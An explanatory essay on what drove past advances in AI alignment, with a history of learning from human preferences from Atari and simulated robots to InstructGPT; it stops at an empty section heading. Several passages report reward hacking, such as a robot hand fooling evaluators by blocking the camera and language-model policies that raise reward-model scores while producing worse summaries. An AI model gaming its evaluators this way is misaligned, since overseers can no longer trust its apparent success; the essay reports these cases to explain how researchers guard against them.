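# What drove past advances in AI alignment: new models, new ideas, cheaper compute or new people

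## The question, and how to answer it for a given advance

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AI agents now do some of this research. The best-known methods include training a model on people's judgments of its answers, having a model criticise and grade its own answers, translating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and using weak supervisors or staged arguments to oversee stronger systems. People in the field disagree about why each method first worked when it did.

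### Researchers or models

Some think that alignment is short of able people. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds good, much as alchemists couldn't. It favours enhancing human intelligence until some researchers are a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, then giving them years or decades to work on the problem. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) supports the same plan. It argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. Even if that is right, it doesn't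 show that intelligence is what alignment research lacks most.

A less exotic version is that the field needs more researchers of the ordinary kind. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company employed about 400, and attributed the team's small size to a lack of strong candidates, since OpenAI would have liked to hire more. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

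Others expect progress to follow from better models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence, and says that some safety methods "can only work on large models". OpenAI went further in 2023 and planned to build an AI system as good at alignment research as a person, then have it solve the rest of the problem. Jan Leike, who led that effort with Ilya Sutskever, discussed it on the AXRP podcast in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He has since moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he writes that such a system is "in sight".

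Critics object to the plan for different reasons. The essay from If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that even AIs doing the research honestly could make mistakes that human reviewers would struggle to catch. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, rejects the assumption that alignment research speeds up as models improve, and says the main shortage is institutional capacity.

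The answer affects what governments and laboratories should do now. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* explains that a pause in AI development gives safety research more time, unless that research needs the newest models, in which case the pause delays it too. Laboratories face a smaller version of this choice when they divide up their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers "front-loading", which means using more of the safety budget early. Knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, but early work has to use worse models and scarcer chips. How much this disadvantage matters depends on whether alignment advances need good models.

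### Models and their sizes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. A pretrained model has been trained only to predict text, not to be helpful or safe. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, targeted dataset, and much alignment work consists of fine-tuning. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That is ten doublings in five years, so someone who wrote down an idea in 2015 and tried it in 2020 could have used models trained with roughly a thousand times as much compute.

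OpenAI's GPT series is a convenient reference for placing other models in time. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so each GPT model was once at or near the frontier and later fell behind it.

| Model | Year | Parameters | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Write fluent paragraphs, though it soon lost the thread |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | over 173 billion | Attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples |
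| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | unpublished | Follow instructions in conversation, as the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | unpublished | Answer exam-level questions in many subjects |
| Successors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | late 2026 | unpublished | Write research code and run routine experiments largely unaided |

A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. Anthropic lists data, computation and better algorithms as the main ingredients of progress, and a small model trained on good data with a good algorithm can beat a larger, older one.

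### Four inputs, and two kinds of compute

An experimental advance in alignment needs an idea, a model on which the idea can work, compute for the experiments, and people able and willing to do them. The limiting factor is the input that arrived last and so let the advance happen when it did. Counting researchers isn't enough to tell whether the people were in place, since ten researchers with the wrong skills, or in an organisation that won't let them run the experiment, may be no use. Similarly, a model counts as having arrived only for researchers who have access to it.

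Compute is the easiest factor to miscount, because it enters twice. A laboratory uses compute to train its base models, and an alignment team then uses more, sometimes a very different amount, to fine-tune one of them, sample its answers or study its internals. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel suggested that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed with the order of magnitude. An alignment researcher at the same company doesn't need another $100 million to fine-tune the result. For that researcher, the large training run provides a new model, so it belongs under new models. Only the cost of the researcher's own experiments belongs under compute.

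Without this separation, compute would get credit for every advance, since every language model took compute to make. Levine (2006) describes a similar problem in epidemiology in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, pointing out that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over fifteen years old and learn nothing about its causes.

A new, better model may score higher on a safety test even if alignment research contributed nothing to the gain. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with training compute. So the advance to explain in each case is the difference between a model with the method and the same model without it.

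### Why percentages fail and dates don't

When an advance needed every one of its inputs, credit for it can't be divided into shares, such as 40% to models and 30% to ideas. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a method raises the number of honest answers a model gives on a test from 20 in 100 to 80 in 100. The gain requires the idea behind the method, a good enough model, compute for fine-tuning and a competent team, and if any of the four is missing, the score stays at 20. If we credit each factor with the gain that would be lost without it, each accounts for 100% of the 60 points, and the shares add up to 400%.

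One could instead add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the improvement it brings, but all the credit would go to whichever came last, because the advance needs all four. Averaging over all 24 possible orders gives each input 25%, since each comes last in six of them. That split would be the same for any advance that needs four inputs, whatever its history, so it gives no information about this one.

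The same arithmetic turns up in medicine. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group in which 35 people fall ill, 21 of them only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because the 21 cases that needed both causes are counted twice. Levine, citing the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, calls attempts to divide up causation in such situations meaningless. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, add that how strong a cause looks depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. A new model will therefore look like a stronger cause than a new idea when untested ideas are plentiful and good models are scarce, and like a weaker one when the reverse is true.

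Timing is a better-behaved question. Suppose that in the invented case someone published the idea in 2015, the experiment became affordable in 2017, the team formed in 2018 and a good enough model appeared in 2020. Ignoring the months of work, the method first succeeds at the latest of these dates:

first success = max(2015, 2017, 2018, 2020) = 2020

If the idea had come three years sooner, the date of the success would not have changed. If the model had come a year sooner, the success would have moved to 2019. If the model had come five years sooner, the success would have moved only to 2018, because there was no team before then. So the model was the limiting factor and delayed the success by two years, and the team was the next limiting factor. This conclusion doesn't require a view on whether models matter more than teams. *Sufficient component cause simulations* applies the same rule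 to disease, where the first complete set of causes produces the outcome.

Real histories are messier in two ways. First, inputs affect each other. A team may form in 2018 because an impressive model has just made the topic attractive, in which case some of the credit for the team belongs to the model. Second, the same advance might have been reached by another route. A cleverer method might have worked on the 2018 model, so the limiting factor is specific to the route researchers took. This fits the definition of a cause by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes. He defined a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions, where the set is sufficient for the result but not necessary for it.

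Another sensible question is how much of one input people would trade for another at a given moment. In an informal poll from late 2025 that Leike reports, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This self-reported figure measures how much they value the tools relative to staff, not what share of an advance the tools account for.

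### Five tests

Five facts about an advance help establish which input came last: the lag, the smallest model it worked on, any earlier failure by the same people, the cost of the experiment, and the history of the people who ran it.

The lag is the time between the first statement of an idea and the first convincing demonstration that it works. If the lag is several years, the limiting factor was probably something other than the idea. If the lag is a few months, the other inputs may well have been in place already. The starting date is easy to set too early, because nearly every method has a vague ancestor. The right starting date is that of the first statement specific enough for a competent reader to have tried the idea.

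The next step is to find the smallest or weakest model on which the method has worked. If a method works on something like GPT-2, a lack of better models can't explain why nobody demonstrated it in 2021. Anthropic's claim that some methods need large models can be checked this way. But a success on a small model needs closer examination, because a later team may have relied on training data from a larger model or on a recipe that took years to refine.

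*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* applies a test of this kind to the whole field. Its dataset holds 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, and a language model scored 477 of them on how much their central result depended on frontier models. Only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Stronger models materially helped another 32.9%, and the remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none. The scoring is rough, since the author's own labels for ten papers matched the model's on five. Every disagreement was by one step on a four-step scale, however, and none concerned the frontier-dependent category.

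These numbers are evidence against the view that alignment research must happen at the frontier, but much weaker evidence against the view that it depends on better models becoming available. The scale compares each paper with the best model of its own time, so a 2024 result on Llama 2, an openly available model from 2023, counts as independent of the frontier even if no 2019 model would have been good enough. The share of work that needed only weaker models or none fell from 88.0% for 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, which the author suggests could reflect the arrival of capable chat models. A method can need a new model without needing the newest one, and the need for a new model is what matters for the timing of an advance.

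The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a case where the same researchers tried the same idea earlier and failed. If their second attempt succeeds, the likely reason is a new model or cheaper compute. But people learn from failure, and the researchers may have improved the method without saying so. Such cases are also hard to find, since most failures go unpublished.

We can compare the cost of the experiment with what groups in the field could spend when the idea first appeared. This cost includes payments to human labellers but not the training of the base model. If the experiment cost a few thousand dollars, compute wasn't the obstacle. If it cost millions and the price had recently collapsed, cheaper compute is a serious candidate for what drove the advance.

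It also matters who did the work. If the team had proposed the idea years before and kept working on it, the field already had people who understood it, and they presumably lacked something else. If newcomers from another discipline succeeded quickly with models and funds that others already had, new people were probably the last thing needed. If the team worked at the company that built the model, they may have had a year's head start on everyone outside.

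### Successes and recollections

The well-known advances are a biased sample, partly because they are all successes. An idea that failed despite a strong model, plenty of compute and a good team seldom gets a name. For example, Leike says that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers, who look for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge, spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for a good answer. They made little progress, and he says they don't really know why. So even if a new model was the last thing to arrive in every famous case, the next model may not produce the next advance.

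Choosing famous papers may also bias the sample towards particular inputs. In *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, 7.3% of the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year needed a frontier model, against 2.7% of all scored papers. The typical paper was "capability-assisted" in the highly cited group and "non-frontier models sufficient" overall. The 7.3% is only seven papers, so the exact figure means little, but the difference still suggests that a history of celebrated results will make models look more important than they were to the field's ordinary work. The dataset omits unpublished research inside the laboratories, which may rely even more on frontier models.

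The other bias is in people's accounts of their own work. Once a method works, the missing piece looks obvious, and people tend to remember the piece they supplied. Theorists and heads of companies that train large models each have reason to think their own kind of work was the key. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be biased in this way, writing of its general picture of AI progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Papers, budgets and failed attempts from before the success are better evidence than interviews from after it. Among the interviews, remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight, as when Amodei told Patel that the study of models' internal workings might have made a lot of progress without frontier models.

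## Learning from human preferences in games and simulated robots, to 2017

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Someone has to write the formula that turns events into rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but it's unclear what formula would work for a task like scrambling an egg well. If the formula only roughly captures the task, the agent may score well without doing what its designers wanted.

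Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. Researchers first got RLHF to work on hard tasks in 2017, before chatbots made it famous. The tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, and most of the method's components were older.

### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the usual problem by starting with the behaviour of someone who already acts well and working out what reward it would maximise. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward that best separated the observed behaviour from the alternatives, and showed that this worked on simple problems.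 But their approach needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and few people can do that for a robot with many joints and a non-human shape.

People can usually judge a task more easily than they can perform it. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch a program play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. The program fitted a linear formula that predicted the person's signal from how a move changed the board, then played the move with the highest prediction. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, compared with 5 for the best rival method at that stage. Some rivals went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so human feedback sped up early learning but did not produce the best eventual play. Giving the feedback took little time. The instructions for Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*,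 had trainers practise for about ten minutes and train the program for about fifteen. But Knox and Stone pointed out that people's standards rise as a program improves, so the same move may earn praise early and none later.

Comparisons avoid some of this, because a person only has to say which of two attempts is better. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted to train swarms of robots, where an expert can neither write a reward for each robot nor demonstrate what it should do. In their 2011 method, the robot makes an attempt, the expert ranks it against the best attempt so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes before trying again. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way of choosing the most useful next attempt. After about 15 rankings, it matched inverse reinforcement learning on two small problems: driving a car up a hill and choosing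 drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable weights, and a fixed rule did the ranking in place of an expert.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) had the expert compare shorter runs of behaviour, produced by two policies starting from the same state. So by 2012 there was a published method for learning a task from such comparisons, with results on four benchmark problems.

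### How the 2017 method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the approach to much harder tasks. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. Their system contains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and trains both in a loop:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulator, at first randomly.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from what the agent did. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the software drops the pair.
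3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward.
5. The new policy behaves differently, and the person compares clips of the new behaviour.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for the person. The software keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and shows the person the pairs for which their predictions differ most.

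The reward model saves human time. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which at 15 steps a second is over 900 hours of play, more than anyone could rate. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, covering about five hours of footage, or roughly half a percent of the play, and the reward model estimated the reward for the rest.

### From two clips to a probability and a loss

A comparison says only that one clip is better, while the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. Add up the rewards that the model predicts for each step of clip A and call the total R(A). Do the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

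P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Suppose that the model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 0.5. Then

P(A preferred) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.818

and the probability that the person prefers B is 0.182. Training then penalises the model by an amount called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln(0.818) = 0.20. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln(0.182) = 1.70. A tie counts as half of each, giving 0.95.

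Suppose the person picked B. The model can reduce its loss by lowering its rewards for what happened in A and raising them for what happened in B. If the totals move to 1.6 and 0.9, the probability of B rises to 0.332 and the loss falls to 1.10. Over hundreds of comparisons, events that often appear in the preferred clips get high rewards, even though nobody told the system which moments mattered. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

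People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. When someone slips on a pair whose totals differ by 10, this correction lowers the loss from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake does less damage. The correction doesn't cover mistakes that follow a pattern. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, warns that leaving a judge's systematic biases out of the formula can lead to poor estimates of what the judge wants.

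### What the agents learned

People supplied 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Most of these people were contractors who had read a short description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The agents never saw the true reward, and the researchers blacked out the score on the Atari screen. The researchers could still use the true reward to measure how well each agent had done, and to build a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

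On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and with 1,400 simulated comparisons the agents did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this instruction helped it more than the true reward did.

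Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents with simulated feedback matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they never caught up. Human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, except in Enduro, where it did clearly better. Enduro is a racing game in which an agent that acts randomly seldom overtakes anyone. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from. In Q*bert, the agent with human feedback couldn't beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, said more harshly that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Q*bert and Breakout.

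These tests show that the method can recover a reward that someone already has. It would be more useful for tasks where no reward exists, and the researchers tried three. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

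The evidence is weak in places. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the other results are averages over three or five runs. The researchers gave the feedback themselves on two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours. The only evidence for the backflip is a video, because there was no true reward to score it against. Still, the gap between these results and a hill-climbing car is too large for a few lucky runs to explain.

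### What went wrong

Some failures came from the reward model. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model had no data on the situations the agent reached later, and it predicted reward badly in them. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Continued feedback prevents this, because the person sees the strange behaviour and votes against it.

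More feedback doesn't help when the person giving it is wrong. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. That works for a robot hand, but it depends on someone noticing the problem.

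The system asked about the pairs on which its reward models disagreed, but in some tasks this gave worse results than asking about random pairs.

### How much of it was new

| Work | What the judge provides | The judge in the experiments | How the system represents what the judge wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008 | Positive or negative signals | People | Linear formula over features of the Tetris board |
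| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Ranking against the best attempt so far | A fixed rule | Linear formula over time spent in each kind of situation |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Choice between two short runs | Simulated | Distance from an unknown ideal policy |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Choice between two short clips | People and simulated | Neural network that reads the robot's state or the game's screen |

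Christiano and colleagues introduced few new concepts. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's work and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with several layers to choose actions.

Some of the engineering was new and mattered. Wilson's group assumed that they could restart the simulator from any state, but the 2017 team's method did not require this. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole attempts, though they suggested looking at fragments in future work. By asking people to compare short clips instead, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

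The last column of the table shows the largest change. A linear formula can express what a person wants only if someone has found features that make those wishes simple. An expert can list such features for Tetris, but nobody had a list for the raw pixels of seven different games. A deep network can learn its own features from the pixels. The policy also relies on learned features, and it has to be able to play the game before anyone's preferences about its play are useful.

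Deep reinforcement learning supplied this between 2013 and 2016. DeepMind researchers trained deep networks on the same seven Atari games in 2013. The 2017 team used an algorithm from 2015 for robots and one from 2016 for Atari. It left both nearly unchanged, adjusting a single setting of the robotics algorithm.

### Why 2017

A reader of Akrour or Wilson could have tried the idea in 2011 or 2012, so the lag was five or six years. Ng and Russell's paper is too early a starting point because it is about demonstrations and gives no method for learning from comparisons.

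The 2012 researchers lacked a training algorithm that worked on hard tasks. Neither money nor model size explains the wait. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of training one Atari agent at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Three hundred such runs would have used less than $10,000 of computing, and a well-funded laboratory could have paid even ten times that price. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, so it had only thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-2's, and it started from random values rather than from a pretrained model. Of the four inputs, the training algorithm comes closest to a new model, because alignment researchers received a capability ready-made from the rest of AI, but larger networks alone wouldn't have provided it.

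There is no record of the 2017 team trying the same thing earlier and failing, so the closest evidence is the history of TAMER. In September 2017, three months after Christiano's paper, researchers published Deep TAMER, a version that uses deep networks. Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* attributes it to engineers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, where Knox and Stone had developed the original. The engineers wanted agents that learn quickly and were not motivated by safety. Two groups with different aims thus moved human feedback to deep networks within months of each other, nine years after the first version of TAMER. This timing suggests that both needed the same advance first.

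The role of new people is harder to judge. Nobody who wrote the 2017 paper had written the earlier papers on learning from comparisons. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and, according to Filan, the host of AXRP, went from there to alignment research at OpenAI in 2017. He had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015, and he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical because human judgments cost too much. His account deserves some caution because he is describing the value of his own work, but it fits the paper, which cites worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours and emphasizes that the feedback is affordable. Leike worked on DeepMind's technical safety team, and Christiano and Dario Amodei had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

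Most of the five-year delay was spent waiting for deep reinforcement learning, although people were the limiting factor by the rule of the latest date. The idea dates from 2012, the algorithms from 2013 to 2016, and the team from 2017. In 2012 the same team would have had no deep reinforcement learning algorithm to use with its reward model. Had it started in 2015, it might have succeeded a year or so sooner, at least on the robots. The wait for people therefore accounts for perhaps one or two years, part of which was the time needed to do the work. Deep reinforcement learning may also have helped bring the team together, because its successes made it easier to take the risks of capable agents seriously.

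The safety researchers probably influenced what the method was used for next more than when it first worked. Someone who wants to train a robot swarm, or to teach an agent a game in fifteen minutes, has little reason to try the method on text. Christiano's group wanted to convey complicated human goals to AI systems, and it was experimenting with language models by mid-2017.

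## Human feedback on language models, 2019 to 2022

The group that had used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do backflips published its first results on text in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI described a version of the method that could handle almost any written request. The models grew more than two hundredfold in between, which explains part of the delay. Badly instructed labellers also caused some of it, and safety researchers helped to build the new models.

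### What changes when the output is text

The Atari agents started from random behaviour, but a text policy starts as a pretrained language model, which can already write. It builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished response. The reward model also starts from a language model, because scoring text requires some understanding of it. Researchers fit the reward model to people's choices with the 2017 formula or a close variant.

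Starting from a pretrained model saves a lot of work, but training can also spoil what the model already does well. The reward model has only seen responses like those the labellers compared. If the policy wanders far from these, it may hit on strange text that gets a high score by mistake, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of it. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a response y to a given prompt,

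total reward = r(y) − β × ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

where r(y) is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, ρ(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 0.1. A sensible reply scores 2.0, and training has made it 20 times more likely. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, which leaves 1.70. A string of nonsense scores 4.0 because of a flaw in the reward model, but the starting model would almost never have written it, and training has made it 10³⁸ times more likely. The penalty is 0.1 × 87.5 = 8.75, which leaves −4.75, so the policy does better with the sensible reply.

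The average of the logarithm in this formula over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. The penalty keeps the text within the range where the reward model is reliable, and it discourages the policy from giving the same stock reply every time. In some of the paper's experiments, labellers were asked to judge only the text's style, so the penalty also served to keep it coherent.

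The policy with the highest total reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a prompt might have only two possible replies, A and B, with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and reward model scores (r) of 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the two products are 0.9 and 0.74, and the best policy gives B a probability of 0.45. If β is 0.1, it gives B a probability of 0.9996. Nobody can do this sum over every possible paragraph of English, so the researchers approximated the best policy with reinforcement learning.

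### GPT-2 and the copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Labellers preferred the models fine-tuned on 5,000 choices per task to the original on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices worked about equally well.

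The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. The model mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text slightly better than the model's summaries.

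The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a hurried labeller can check it quickly. The researchers had also failed to convey what they wanted. On choices among four options, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries.

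GPT-2's weakness was part of the problem too. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news. A version first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate, because it swapped names and merged sentences that didn't belong together. Labellers who marked down copying would often have had to choose between summaries with different mistakes.

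### Summaries that people preferred for the right reasons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried again within a year and succeeded, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Six of the nine authors had worked on the unsuccessful 2019 paper. The cause of the improvement is hard to isolate because they changed several things at once. They moved to GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They also trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking that labellers and researchers agreed. They collected labels in large batches instead of the constant stream used in 2019, which had made bad work hard to catch in time.

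This time labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons, all on Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over those the posters wrote themselves. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, winning about 65% of the time even after a correction for its longer summaries. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size. It also summarized news articles well without having been trained on them.

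The smaller model's result suggests that the labels mattered more than the new models in ending the copying. The smaller model had 1.3 billion parameters, only 1.7 times as many as the GPT-2 model used the year before, and the number of comparisons had barely changed. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes and found that doubling the size raised their accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. On that trend, moving from GPT-2 to the smaller model would have raised accuracy by little more than 1%. This is rough evidence, since a reward model's accuracy isn't the same as a policy's ability to paraphrase, and the newer models may also have had better pretraining. But a reward model that predicted the 2019 labels more accurately would only have rewarded copying more reliably.

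The experiments also showed why the penalty matters. As the researchers let the policy move further from its starting point, labellers liked its summaries more at first, then less. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model corresponded to worse summaries.

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (GPUs are the chips used to train neural networks), or about $23,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Labeling took thousands of hours and probably cost more. A large laboratory could afford both, but few university groups could have done so easily.

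### InstructGPT

Summarization is one task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, from brainstorming to rewriting, in three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
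2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning then trained the imitating model to score well under the reward model, on 31,000 prompts.

Ranking responses is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The second stage therefore produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

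The researchers trained the resulting models, called InstructGPT, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the largest model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. New labellers who hadn't produced any training data had similar preferences. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, the InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

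Other measures improved less. The models were about as biased as GPT-3, and the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on a test of truthfulness. Because they were better at following instructions, including harmful ones, they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt told them to be as biased as possible.

The fine-tuning took much less compute than training the underlying model. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.

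| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitation stage of InstructGPT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT | 60 | 1.6% |

The fine-tuning figures cover single runs, but Ouyang and colleagues add that all their experiments and data together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. Anyone who could afford to train GPT-3 could therefore afford to train InstructGPT. Outsiders lacked GPT-3's parameters and the prompts used to train InstructGPT. Most of these prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote the first ones, because customers seldom typed plain instructions into a model that couldn't follow them.

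### A helpful and harmless assistant

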